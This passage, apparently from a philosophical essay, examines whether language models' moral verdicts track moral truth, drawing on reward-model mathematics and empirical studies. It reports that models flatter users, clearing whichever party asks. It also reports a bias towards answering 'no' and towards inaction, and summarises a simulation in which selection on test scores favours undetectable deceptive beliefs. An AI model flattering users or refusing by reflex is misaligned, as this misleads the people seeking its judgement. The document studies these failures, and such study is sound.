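The readings are stable where nearly everyone agrees and vary with the speaker where people disagree, as they would if the model represented people's moral opinions. The stable readings are not evidence that the model tracks moral truth, because common opinion about lying to one's supervisor is presumably true. The experiment also doesn't show that this pattern is specific to morality, since readings of contested factual claims, such as claims about election fraud, shifted with the speaker's politics too.

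There is some evidence that chat models respond to pressure differently on moral and factual questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether nine chat models would change their answers under pressure. On factual questions, the models changed their answers 40.2 percent of the time when the pressure was towards the correct answer and 31.8 percent when it was away from it. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8 and 37.1 percent. More capable models were better at distinguishing correct from incorrect pressure on factual questions, but not on moral ones. However, chat models have also been trained with the approval reward, so prediction may not be the cause, and the test's "correct" moral answers are disputable.

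The pattern for acceptability may cover norms in general, not just moral ones. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that in all 14 models it examined, a single direction separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct for both moral judgments and other judgments about norms. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* concludes that models represent the conflict in a dilemma rather than a settled answer, as one would expect if the writers they learned from hadn't settled such dilemmas either.

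Training for prediction alone therefore favours models that accurately represent people's moral opinions and their reasons for them. Such a model can write as an eighteenth-century Quaker attacking the slave trade or as a planter defending it.

The map may also contain a concept of what is in fact wrong. Suppose that careful moral thinkers gradually converge on a view, and that this view is true. A pattern that represents the view would help a model predict what they write, and it would match the moral facts. But training would have favoured a pattern representing their view just as strongly if they had been converging on a false one.

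## Human approval as a selection pressure

A model that can write as either the Quaker or the planter still needs a default voice to work as a chatbot. Developers choose that voice largely through the approval reward.

### Turning preferences into a number

Raters usually compare answers rather than score them, so developers need a way to get from comparisons to a reward. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a number r, and the gap between two answers' numbers determines how often raters prefer one to the other:

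P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is 1 unit higher wins about 73 percent of the time.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he refused to visit his sick father, and asks whether this was wrong. One answer says that he did nothing wrong, and another says that he did. Raters pick the answer they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, much as a language model learns to predict words. It gives each answer a number, called a reward, and is trained to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 73 of every 100 raters pick the first answer, its reward is 1 unit higher than the second's.

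The raters may have preferred the first answer because they thought the man was in the right or because they found the other answer harsh. The reward is the same in both cases, since it is a single number that doesn't include their reasons.

### How tuning changes the verdicts

Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward. If nothing else counted, it might drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the software tries to maximise

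average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how costly it is to move. The best possible result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", since the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

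Suppose the starting model gives the man each verdict half the time. Raters favour the flattering verdict by 1 unit, and β is 0.5. If p is the new probability of the flattering verdict, the software is maximising

p − 0.5 × [p ln(p ÷ 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.5)]

This is highest when ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 2. At that point the odds of the flattering verdict are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and its probability has risen from 50 percent to about 88 percent.

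Only 73 percent of raters preferred the flattering verdict, so tuning has exaggerated their preference. With β at 0.1, the model would give that verdict more than 99.99 percent of the time. The prediction objective doesn't do this, because it rewards a model for matching the proportions in the text.

The outcome still depends on the starting model. If that model had given the flattering verdict only 1 percent of the time, the same reward would have raised this to about 7 percent. Approval mostly selects among answers that earlier training has already made likely. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

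Tuning resembles updating by Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Tuning multiplies the odds of a verdict by exp(difference in reward ÷ β), as if raters liking the verdict were evidence that it is correct. This is harmless if raters tend to like correct verdicts, but misleading if they like verdicts for other reasons.

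### Clearing whoever asks

Flattery is one such reason. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. Sycophancy is hard to measure in moral cases because people disagree about the right answer, but Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measured it without settling who is right. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged each of these writers not at fault. They then had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side, and asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version.

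On average, the models cleared both parties in 48 percent of the conflicts. The rate ranged from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for a small Llama model. In one case, a daughter refused to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". GPT-4o cleared whichever of them asked.

If exactly one party to a conflict is at fault, a model that clears both is wrong about one of them, so its accuracy on such pairs can't be above half. Vavova's objection to debunkers has little force here, because nobody has to know which party is at fault to establish this.

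The figure also limits how strongly a favourable verdict supports a user's innocence. A model that clears both parties 48 percent of the time must clear the guilty party at least 48 percent of the time, and it can clear the innocent party at most 100 percent of the time. A "not at fault" verdict is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.48, or about 2.1, times as likely for an innocent user as for a guilty one. A user who was 50 percent confident that she was innocent should be at most 68 percent confident after the model clears her.

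These calculations assume that one party must be at fault, which is not always true. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models and give an example in which a 15-year-old is angry with her mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. Many people would blame neither of them. The share of real contradictions is therefore probably lower than the reported rates, though it would be surprising if neither party were at fault in nearly half of these conflicts.

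Klem and Peters also found that the rate depends on how people reach the model. Gemini 3 Flash cleared both parties in 11 percent of conflicts through the developer interface and 21 percent in the consumer app. The rate rose from 20 to 45 percent for ChatGPT-5.3 and from 22 to 38 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but fell from 82 to 43 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Companies may have caused the increases by adding instructions to their apps that ask for warmth, but the study did not test this. If so, training does not explain all of the flattery.

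The evidence that approval causes the flattery is indirect. Cheng and colleagues examined the preference data that developers use for tuning. When users asked for advice, 38 percent of the preferred answers validated their feelings, against 33 percent of the rejected ones. Preferred answers were also vaguer, but were no more likely to accept the user's description of the situation. These differences are small, although tuning can magnify them. The researchers did not check whether raters also preferred favourable moral verdicts, and an answer can validate someone's feelings without clearing them of blame. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the benchmark's measures of single replies for counting warmth as sycophancy, but describes the test with paired stories as more direct.

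Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that preferences can change moral verdicts. They tried to reduce the problem by tuning models on preferences for answers that served a particular value, such as honesty or responsibility. The tuned models cleared both parties less often, in 23 percent of conflicts in the best case. The rate therefore changes with what the tuning rewards, and developers could lower it.

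### A bias towards "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of tuning. They gave moral dilemmas to four chat models and a sample of Americans. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models showed a stronger bias toward inaction than people did and tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

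404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second bias. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias tends to answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help. In scenarios like this, rewording the question shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

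The preference for inaction showed up even in questions about generosity. One question was about a person who hates a job that helps many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant doing something new. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

A preference for inaction might be partly correct, since many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. That argument can't justify the bias towards "no", because whether you ought to help your roommate doesn't depend on whether someone asks if you should help or if you shouldn't. A model that answers "no" to both questions is wrong at least once. This contradiction is clearer than most of those on Reddit, where both parties might be innocent.

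According to Dolan, the researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, another was the ordinary chat version, and the third, called Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed both biases strongly. Further training therefore doesn't produce the biases by itself, and its objective seems to matter.

This is the best evidence so far that chatbot tuning can separate a model's moral verdicts from the moral features of a case. However, it comes from a single family of models. Chatbot tuning also includes training on sample conversations, so the comparison can't show how much of the bias came from the approval reward.

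### Borrowed moral language

Approval might also shape the reasons a model gives. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested this using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages. People cite punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, other people's expectations and the law at stages 3 and 4, and abstract principles such as rights and human dignity at stages 5 and 6.

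The researchers collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six dilemmas, including Kohlberg's case of Heinz, who could save his dying wife by stealing a drug. Other language models assigned each answer to a stage. About 86 percent of the answers fell in stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20 percent for human adults. Another 10 percent fell in stage 4, compared with about half for adults. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

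Some models also gave high-minded reasons for choices the researchers associated with lower stages. The researchers call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that alignment training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it in people.

The data show that models use this language, but they are weak evidence that the language comes from human approval. All the models had already been tuned, so the study has no untuned baseline. The type of tuning had no significant effect overall (p = 0.065). Kasat and colleagues point to a model tuned for programming, which had a sparser moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 5.22. Training on prediction alone might produce the same language, since published discussions of the Heinz dilemma are full of appeals to rights and principles. The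 researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that the highest stages closely resemble what raters are supposed to reward.

The mismatch between reasons and choices is also hard to interpret, because Kohlberg scored people on their reasons and not on whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug. Still, if raters reward talk of dignity regardless of the verdict, such talk is poor evidence that concern for dignity led to the verdict. The reasons could still be good, just as Marx's arguments could be good even if his skin disease influenced them.

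### A simulation of selection by testing

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied what happens when developers select for something that is only correlated with what they want. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has a test signal, which determines how well the belief does when evaluators test the model, and a true value, which represents how much good it would do in the world. Models that score well on the test are more likely to be copied into the next generation, and true value has no direct effect on copying. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative, regardless of anyone's intentions.

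In the simplest version, the two numbers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ (a different quantity from the ρ in the experiment on truth directions). The share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

This share is 25 percent if signal and value are unrelated and about 10 percent if their correlation, ρ, is 0.8. Selection made the unrelated case worse, raising the share to about 35 percent. With a perfect correlation, the share was zero. The final test scores were nearly the same at every correlation, so an evaluator who saw only the scores couldn't have told a good population from a bad one.

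A second version used three clusters of beliefs, one of which scored well on the test but had negative true value. When this cluster made up 10 percent of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32 percent at the end.

Eicher also tried some remedies. Gradually improving the evaluators, so that the test signal matched true value more closely, reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value when done on its own. The best results came from combining both changes with mutation, which introduced new beliefs into the population. He did not test the three in pairs, so it is unclear whether all of them are needed.

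The simulation resembles developers choosing which models to build on more than it resembles tuning a single network. It also can't be used to determine whether human approval tracks moral truth, because Eicher chose the correlation himself. A realist who trusts the raters will think the correlation is high in the moral case, while a debunker will say we have no independent way to measure it. The simulation does show how much the outcome depends on this correlation, and that good test results don't reveal how high it is.

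### Written principles and AI raters

When an AI system does the rating, it follows principles that the developers wrote. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model in training also criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles. The mathematics of tuning is the same as with human raters, and only the source of the reward differs.

Written principles have an advantage over unguided preferences. Developers can include a rule that the verdict should be the same whichever party is asking, and outsiders can read and criticise it. A human rater who likes to see the user comforted leaves no written record of that preference for outsiders to criticise.

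The principles are written by people with moral views, which a debunker will question like anyone else's. The AI rater that applies the principles interprets a word such as "cruel" using a concept it learned from human text, and perhaps from an earlier round of training on approval. If that concept is faulty, the fault passes into the new model.

AI raters can also apply a written standard differently from people. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o, using their instructions for judging replies, agreed with a majority of human experts at least 83 percent of the time. Klem and Peters reused the instructions on 100 newer replies, and GPT-4o judged that 53 percent of them accepted the user's framing of the situation uncritically. Two human annotators put the figure at 31 and 36 percent, and they agreed with each other much more often than either did with GPT-4o. An AI rater that made the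 same kind of error during tuning would make it throughout the training run, with no other rater's judgments to average it out.

### Which pressure is more damaging

Training on human approval, like training on text prediction, can connect a model to moral truth only through people. It adds the judgments of raters to those of the people who wrote the training text. Raters have their own motives, and they may like an answer because it is pleasant, confident or long.

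Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that before tuning, a model says "not at fault" to 70 percent of innocent users and 30 percent of guilty ones. Developers then tune it with β at 0.5, and raters favour one verdict by 1 unit. The table shows the results if raters always favour the flattering verdict and if they always favour the correct one.

| | Clears innocent users | Clears guilty users | Ratio |
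|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Raters favour flattery | 95% | 76% | 1.2 |
| Raters favour the correct verdict | 95% | 5% | 17 |

Flattery brings the ratio close to 1, so the case for debunking a favourable verdict is nearly at full strength. But flattery weakens the case for debunking an unfavourable verdict. Before tuning, the model was 2.3 times as likely to blame a guilty user as an innocent one, and afterwards it is more than 4 times as likely. Criticism from such a model deserves attention, as it would from a friend who hardly ever criticises anybody.

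Approval is therefore not always worse than prediction. It makes a model's verdicts less informative when what raters like has little to do with what is right, and more informative when raters can tell right from wrong. Prediction teaches a model to answer as either the planter or the Quaker would. Approval can do what prediction can't and make the model more likely to answer as the Quaker would, if raters prefer his answers.

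The studies of sycophancy and wording suggest that, in practice, approval has often made verdicts less informative. The debunker of verdicts therefore has a stronger case against approval than against prediction. It is less clear that the same holds for concepts, because all these studies measured what models say, and tuning can change that without changing much inside the model, as it did in the model that played Darwin. A chatbot that tells the man he did nothing wrong may still have an internal pattern that groups his conduct with wrong acts. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably helps preserve such patterns. A debunker who targets the concept should therefore concentrate on prediction, since the concept formed mostly through it.

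### Raters who respond to reasons

A realist can reply that none of this is essential to approval. People often approve of an answer because it gives a good reason, and better raters should do so more reliably. Informed raters have heard from the other party to the conflict, and reflective raters have had time to notice that they would judge the case differently if the roles were reversed. If moral reasons influence anyone's judgments, they presumably influence judgments made under these conditions.

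Varied raters might help too. If 11 raters each have a 60 percent chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 raters, this rises to about 98 percent. But this works only if each rater does better than chance, which is what the debunker doubts. If each were right 40 percent of the time, a larger panel would be more likely to be wrong. Raters who share a prejudice also don't make independent errors, so a panel from many cultures and backgrounds is more useful than a larger one recruited from a single place.

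Even if reflection removes some errors, the debunker can still ask why the remaining judgments should match facts that are independent of everyone's attitudes. Some realists will answer that what people approve of on reflection is at least somewhat good, and some of their opponents hold that such approval is part of what makes a moral claim true. Without a claim like these, using better raters helps answer only the debunker's objections about flattery, wording and style.

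That part is considerable, but the design of the reward can reduce it. Developers could show raters both sides of a conflict and withhold the reward from any model that tells both parties they are right when only one can be. They could ask every question in both forms, "Should I leave?" and "Should I stay?", and reward only consistent answers. They could collect separate ratings for how pleasant an answer is and whether its verdict is right, so that raters' enjoyment of an answer no longer counts as evidence that it is correct. Cheng and colleagues suggest rewarding long-term benefit rather than immediate preference. A user might rate advice about a quarrel again months later, when she knows how it turned out.

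Changing the question without changing the training seems to have much less effect. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that there was no user to please, the share of conflicts in which GPT-4o cleared both parties fell only from 40 to 35 percent. For a large Llama model, the share hardly changed.

Most of these designs reward consistency or remove an influence that nearly everyone agrees is irrelevant, so developers can adopt them without deciding contested moral questions. But a consistent bigot would pass every consistency test, so the reward also has to respond to the features that make acts right or wrong, for instance by including ratings from the people an act would affect. If wrongness consists partly in suffering, as many naturalists think, these ratings carry information about wrongness. If wrongness is a non-natural fact with no effects, the ratings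 can show how much an act hurts people, but the debunker will still ask how anyone knows that hurting them is wrong.

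## Language models as heirs of evolved human moral beliefs

Training connects a language model to moral truth mainly through the people who wrote the text it learns from and rated its answers. If Street is right, natural selection had already distorted those people's moral beliefs. A model might inherit the distortion, add to it, or remove some of it by combining what many people wrote.

### The chain from moral truth to a model

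If moral facts influence a model at all, they presumably do so in steps:

moral truth → human beliefs → text → model

Errors can enter at each step. Street's argument concerns the first step. At the second, people write down only some of what they believe, and some people write far more than others. A man who is content to look after his mother probably posts less about family duty than a man who resents it. At the third, training can favour something other than accuracy, as it does when raters like flattery.

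A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits how much can reach the end of such a chain. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is how much learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X on average, measured in bits. Let T be the moral truth, H what people believe and M the model's verdicts. If T affects M only through H, then

I(T; M) ≤ I(T; H)

A language model's moral verdicts can't carry more information about moral truth than the human beliefs it learned from, just as a photocopier can't restore a word blotted out of the original. This holds even if moral truths are necessary, because people can be uncertain about necessary truths, such as the billionth digit of pi.

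Suppose that people answer yes-or-no moral questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and that a model gives the same answer as people 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that its copying errors have nothing to do with whether people are right. The model is then right if both steps succeed or if both fail:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If "yes" is correct half the time, people's answers carry 0.28 bits of information per question and the model's carry 0.17. People are 4 times as likely to call an act wrong when it is wrong as when it isn't, and the model is about 2.8 times as likely.

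That is a modest loss, and most of the model's errors come from the first step. If people were right only 50 percent of the time, the model would be too, however faithfully it copied them. So someone who accepts Street's argument about human beliefs has a second argument against the model's verdicts, which applies even if training reproduces those beliefs perfectly.

The model could do better than 74 percent if it departed from people mainly where they were wrong. At best, every departure would correct a mistake, and the model would be right 90 percent of the time. But it could reliably identify people's mistakes only with information about moral truth that their beliefs don't contain. On a naturalist view, some of that information might come from factual records. For example, a slave trader's ledger records how many people died on a voyage, whatever the trader thought of the trade. If wrongness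 consists partly in suffering and death, the ledger contains information about wrongness that doesn't depend on the trader's moral beliefs, and the inequality doesn't apply.

### Pooling many writers

The other possible source of correction is other people. The inequality limits a model to the information in all its writers' beliefs combined, which can be far more than the information in any one writer's beliefs. If 101 independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, like the earlier panel of raters, a single judge's answer gives about 0.03 bits of information about the correct answer. The majority verdict is right about 98 percent of the time and gives about 0.86 bits.

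Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, demonstrated a version of this with chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in games between humans rated below a certain level. A model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500, but only when the program almost always chose the most likely move. If the program instead picked moves in proportion to their probabilities, it would in effect imitate a randomly chosen player, and the paper proves that this can't beat the best player in the data. Choosing the most likely move amounts to a majority vote. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and they blunder in different positions, so the vote removes many blunders.

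A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these games were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but 1500-rated players also mostly lack ideas that 2000-rated players have, and voting can't supply ideas that hardly any of the voters have.

Writers share the errors that Street alleges. If selection led people everywhere to care too little about strangers, reading more writers won't fix it. Suppose each of the 101 judges is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but a common bias affects three questions in ten. Each judge is right 25 percent of the time on those questions and 75 percent of the time on the rest. The majority will be right on almost all the unaffected questions and wrong on almost all the others, so it will be right about 70 percent of the time. A million judges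 would do no better. On the affected questions, pooling reduces accuracy from 25 percent to almost zero. Krestnikov's networks had a similar problem, since they did not favor true solutions over ones that followed a consistent false rule.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for ways around shared errors. They trained models on paragraphs by simulated experts about imaginary people and places. When the experts' errors were random, a model that learned from 100 experts, each of whom knew only a fifth of the facts, answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. This worked because the false answers were spread across many names. Many moral questions have only two answers, so if writers were right only a fifth of the time, the wrong answer would be more common than the right one.

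A model can learn the truth about a subject even when people who know little about it share a misconception, if the people who know better write about it more. In one experiment, each expert knew 1 percent or 10 percent of the facts, and the models became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. Something similar may happen with morality, though there is no general reason to expect those who are right about a moral question to write the most. Abolitionists wrote a great deal about slavery, and most people who gave it no thought wrote nothing, but planters with money at stake wrote about it too.

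A model can also combine what different people know. Abreu and colleagues trained models that correctly answered 34 percent of questions requiring facts from two experts, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut. The models got over 60 percent right when they wrote out the intermediate step. If one writer argues that suffering is bad no matter who suffers, and a vet describes how pigs behave when they are in pain, a model could combine these into a conclusion about farming that neither writer drew and most writers reject. This is the most promising way to correct an error that nearly everyone shares, but it works only if the moral principle is sound, and Street would ask why we should trust it.

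Pooling moral beliefs can therefore correct less when more people share the same errors. If culture shaped our values more than natural selection did, as Levy and Levy argue, many errors will differ between societies, and a model that learned equally from all societies could cancel some of them out.

### Partiality in models

Language models reproduce some of the patterns that Street describes. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models trained only to predict text, and some of those with further training, produced completions that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) found a similar bias in ten Chinese models, across 240 social groups. A model that predicts text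 well will complete such sentences as people do, so these results show that the models have learned the bias, but not that their own moral judgements follow it.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates models' judgments of what is right from their predictions of what people do. Six models read short stories about someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The stories varied in how serious the crime was and whether the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether they would report it themselves. In one story, a witness's best friend breaks into a house and steals the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right, but that loyalty keeps people from doing it.

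The other models answered in much the same way. They predicted that people would often protect those close to them, but in the typical condition they said over 90 percent of the time that reporting was right. What they said they would do themselves was close to what they said was right. The study treats this as a possible defect, because the models ignore social ties that matter to people. A realist who thinks we are too partial to our relatives would welcome it, since partiality to kin accounts for two of the six widespread judgments that Street lists. But some partiality remained even in the models' answers about what is right, where they favoured reporting somewhat less often as the culprit got closer to the witness.

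Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found a similar weakening. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would prevent some harm, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. Then they changed one detail, for instance by making the hostages "your family". This made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule. On average, though, the models responded less to family ties than to an explicit statement of the benefits. The 132 people surveyed responded more to family ties. Their support for breaking the rule rose by 12 percentage points when the victims were relatives and by 8 when the benefits were spelled out.

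These results warrant some caution because a model's verdict can depend on trivial details. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that answers changed when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Sauter and Schirmer reduced this problem by averaging over several wordings and both orders of the options.

### Animals and other cultures

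The evidence about animals is more mixed. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested models for speciesism, or discrimination based on species. They used 1,003 statements, such as one praising a soft new jacket made of pigskin. On average, the models classified 86 percent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 percent as morally wrong. They condemned 49 percent of statements about fur and 28 percent of those about meat, which roughly matches Western opinion.

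In another test, the model must choose which of two sinking boats to save. The models nearly always saved one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs. Adults favoured humans less strongly than the models did, and children less strongly still. This looks like an inherited bias that training has made worse. However, when a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, people favoured the human and the models had no preference. The models may therefore be weighing mental ability rather than species. Jotautaitė and colleagues also point out that the models had probably seen these questionnaires in training.

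A debunker can't settle whether favouring humans is an error without relying on moral beliefs. The models' unequal treatment of different animals is harder to defend. When asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals, they refused 95 percent of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins, but complied 59 percent of the time for pigs, cows and chickens. Natural selection can't be the whole explanation, since people in some countries eat dogs. The models seem to have inherited a custom of the societies that produced most of their training text.

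Models also misjudge what people in different societies value. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study in which Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked models to predict how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about morality. Compared with the answers of 90,802 people, the models overestimated the moral concerns of Westerners and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Asking in local languages didn't remove the error. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that other studies also found a Western bias, with models reproducing the norms that dominate their training text.

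This is a clear case of a model making things worse, because information present in human beliefs failed to reach the model. We can establish this without any moral premises, since the surveys show what people in those countries believe. It also weakens the argument for pooling, because errors can't cancel out across cultures if most of the writers come from only a few cultures.

### The same verdict for different reasons

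The 90 percent agreement in the worked example is realistic. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 500 short moral cases and compared them with language models' verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority in 88 or 89 percent of cases.

The models' reasons matched people's much less well. In one case, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. The three human judges and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the judges classified it as irrelevant to whether he should pay, while the models classified it as morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people's most common classification was "irrelevant", at 38 percent, while the three leading models classified the excuse as "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. People also appealed to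 promises more often than the models did.

Two judges who agree for different reasons may disagree about a new case. Suppose a woman promised her dying uncle to keep his letters private, and nobody would suffer or feel insulted if she published them. Someone who thinks promises matter in themselves will object to publication. A concept of wrongness that depends mainly on harm and disrespect might not apply to publishing them, even though it matched people's judgments about every earlier broken promise. The 90 percent figure may therefore hold only for cases like the ones tested.

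The study had only five human judges, all with a broadly Central European background, and the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its verdict. But if the finding holds more generally, a debunker can't assume that models inherit every human distortion intact, nor can a realist assume the same of every human insight.

### Attitudes without the needs behind them

Someone might object that Street's explanation of attitudes such as partiality to one's own children doesn't apply to a model. A model has no children and doesn't need to eat. It has inherited the content of our attitudes without the needs that gave rise to them, so nothing in its own history made partiality useful.

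The debunking argument doesn't require partiality to have been useful to the model. A clerk who copies a forged will may have no motive to deceive, but the copy is no better as evidence than the forgery. Similarly, if our moral attitudes became common for reasons unconnected with moral truth, a model that learned those attitudes from us provides no better evidence that they are correct.

A model's lack of needs might still make some biases easier to correct. A model has no family to protect, so it lacks the strong motive a man has to find excuses for a brother who has robbed a house. This could partly explain why the models in the study of witnesses favoured reporting even though they understood loyalty, but raters may also have rewarded law-abiding answers.

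Human needs can correct moral beliefs as well as distort them. People who work fourteen hours a day find out what is wrong with a rule that requires it, even if everyone has taught them that hard work is good for the character. A model never gets tired, so it can learn this only from complaints that people have written down. It may also pick up a human attitude without having the need behind it. People have good reason to fear death, and a model trained on their writing may describe being switched off in the same terms, but this is poor evidence that being switched off is bad for the model.

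### When models agree

When models from several companies all condemn an act, their agreement is weaker evidence that the act is wrong if they learned their moral beliefs from the same people. Suppose that three models classify an act as wrong and that each is right 74 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, their agreement should raise our confidence that the act is wrong from 50 to about 96 percent. But if they all learned from the same people, who are right 80 percent of the time, and each made its own copying errors, their agreement should raise our confidence only to just under 80 percent. Agreement from a thousand more models would make us surer of what those people believe, but it could not raise our confidence that the act is wrong above 80 percent.

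Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so they may be less useful for checking one another.

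The same is true of forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training text, similar tuning and similar designs as possible causes, but doesn't separate their effects. Neither study was about morality, but the three leading models that Machidon and colleagues tested agreed with one another on 91 percent of moral verdicts, slightly more often than the human judges agreed among themselves.

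A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies could not raise that number above about 1.5. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one model alone, which was right 70.2 percent of the time.

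*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that such figures depend on how much agreement we would expect anyway. Some questions are hard for everyone, so two models with nothing in common might still fail on the same ones. This matters for deciding whether shared training text caused the agreement, but much less for deciding how far to trust it. If ten students fall for the same trick question, their agreement is no evidence that their answer is right, even if they never met.

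Agreement among models would be better evidence if they had learned from different people, for example if each had been trained on text from a different century. Even then, natural selection would have shaped everyone who wrote the text.

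## Models trained on different texts as a test of the premises

Debunkers often claim that we would have held different moral beliefs if our history had been different. Nobody can rerun human evolution to test this, but researchers can train two language models on different texts and compare what the models classify as wrong.

### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that any social animal with an intellect like ours would acquire a conscience, though not necessarily the same one as ours. As an extreme case, he imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

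The writer Frances Cobbe predicted that virtue would not survive general acceptance of this theory. Darwin replied that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a superior bee would want a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had limited their populations by killing baby girls. Lillehammer points out in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that these two replies are hard to reconcile. If whatever benefits the community is right, Darwin has to approve of infanticide wherever it benefited the community. He never explains when a change in circumstances justifies a change in moral beliefs.

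Lillehammer distinguishes two sceptical challenges. The contingency challenge is that we would have had different moral beliefs if we had evolved differently, even with the same moral facts. The inflexibility challenge, which is the familiar insensitivity objection, is that in some circumstances we would have kept our moral beliefs even if they had been mistaken. A clock that every visitor resets at whim is unreliable in the first way, and a stopped clock is unreliable in the second.

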